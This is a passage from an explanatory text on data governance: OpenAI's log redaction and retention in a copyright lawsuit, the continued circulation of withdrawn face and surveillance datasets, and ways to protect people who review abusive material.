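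To remove personal details, OpenAI made more than 19 billion redactions in the first version of the 20-million-conversation sample it delivered. The judge put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the sample, and the publishers' experts found similarly low rates, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

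The News Plaintiffs argue that the sample is biased. They say OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order, so it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample, and that it had to replace another 731,402 because of a processing error. If they are right, users lost control over when their chats would be deleted, and the court still did not get all the evidence. The judge had not ruled on the request for sanctions by September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the publishers were also still waiting on 2 November for a decision on whether the main copyright questions need a trial.

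The maker of the CV-screening tool should therefore not promise applicants unconditional deletion. It could promise to delete their answers by a certain date unless a court orders otherwise, and to tell them if a court does. Deleting the answers early leaves less data that a court could order the maker to keep, but once the maker has reason to expect a lawsuit, deleting relevant records may be unlawful.

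### Datasets that circulate after withdrawal

Publishing a dataset makes deletion even harder. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, its collection of scraped photographs, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of more than 2,000 people on its campus. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two collections or a third one, of faces. They found that copies and altered versions of the withdrawn collections remained available and that researchers went on using them. Models trained on MS-Celeb-1M were still available too.

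Some of this reuse has a good purpose. Racial Faces in the Wild, a collection for testing whether face recognition works equally well across racial groups, took its pictures from MS-Celeb-1M. A person who wanted her photo removed would have had to trace it through both collections and any others built from them.

Peng and colleagues criticise the unclear explanations for the withdrawals, because a researcher who finds a dead link may look for another copy. A withdrawal notice should state the reason and also ask people to delete any datasets derived from the original. Even Sony, which notifies everyone who has downloaded FHIBE, cannot see whether they comply with its notices.

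### Protecting people who review abusive material

Checking some kinds of data can harm the people who do it. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse and other violence for a filter that OpenAI was building, mostly for less than $2 an hour. All four workers the magazine interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) found that moderators who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. The link was weaker for those with supportive colleagues. The survey cannot prove that support protects people, because those coping badly may see their colleagues as less supportive.

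Experiments suggest that changing how images appear can reduce their emotional impact on reviewers. In a 2019 experiment with working reviewers at Google, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan found that showing images in grey significantly reduced this impact, but blurring the whole image made the work difficult. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, let people uncover only the parts of a blurred image they needed, which reduced the emotional impact without making their decisions slower or less accurate. Both studies measured short-term feelings, so it is unclear whether these methods prevent lasting trauma.

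Counselling should be available throughout the work and afterwards, from someone who does not report to the reviewer's manager. A compulsory debriefing session after a bad day is not a good substitute. In trials with survivors of accidents and other traumatic events, single debriefing sessions did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and UK health guidelines advise against them.

The most reliable way to protect reviewers is to show them less of the material. Software can match known images and sort the rest, so that reviewers see only the doubtful ones. To check the first reviewer's work, a second person can look at a random tenth of those images instead of all of them. For 2,000 doubtful images, that means 2,200 viewings in total instead of 4,000. Reviewers should be able to stop at any time without losing pay.
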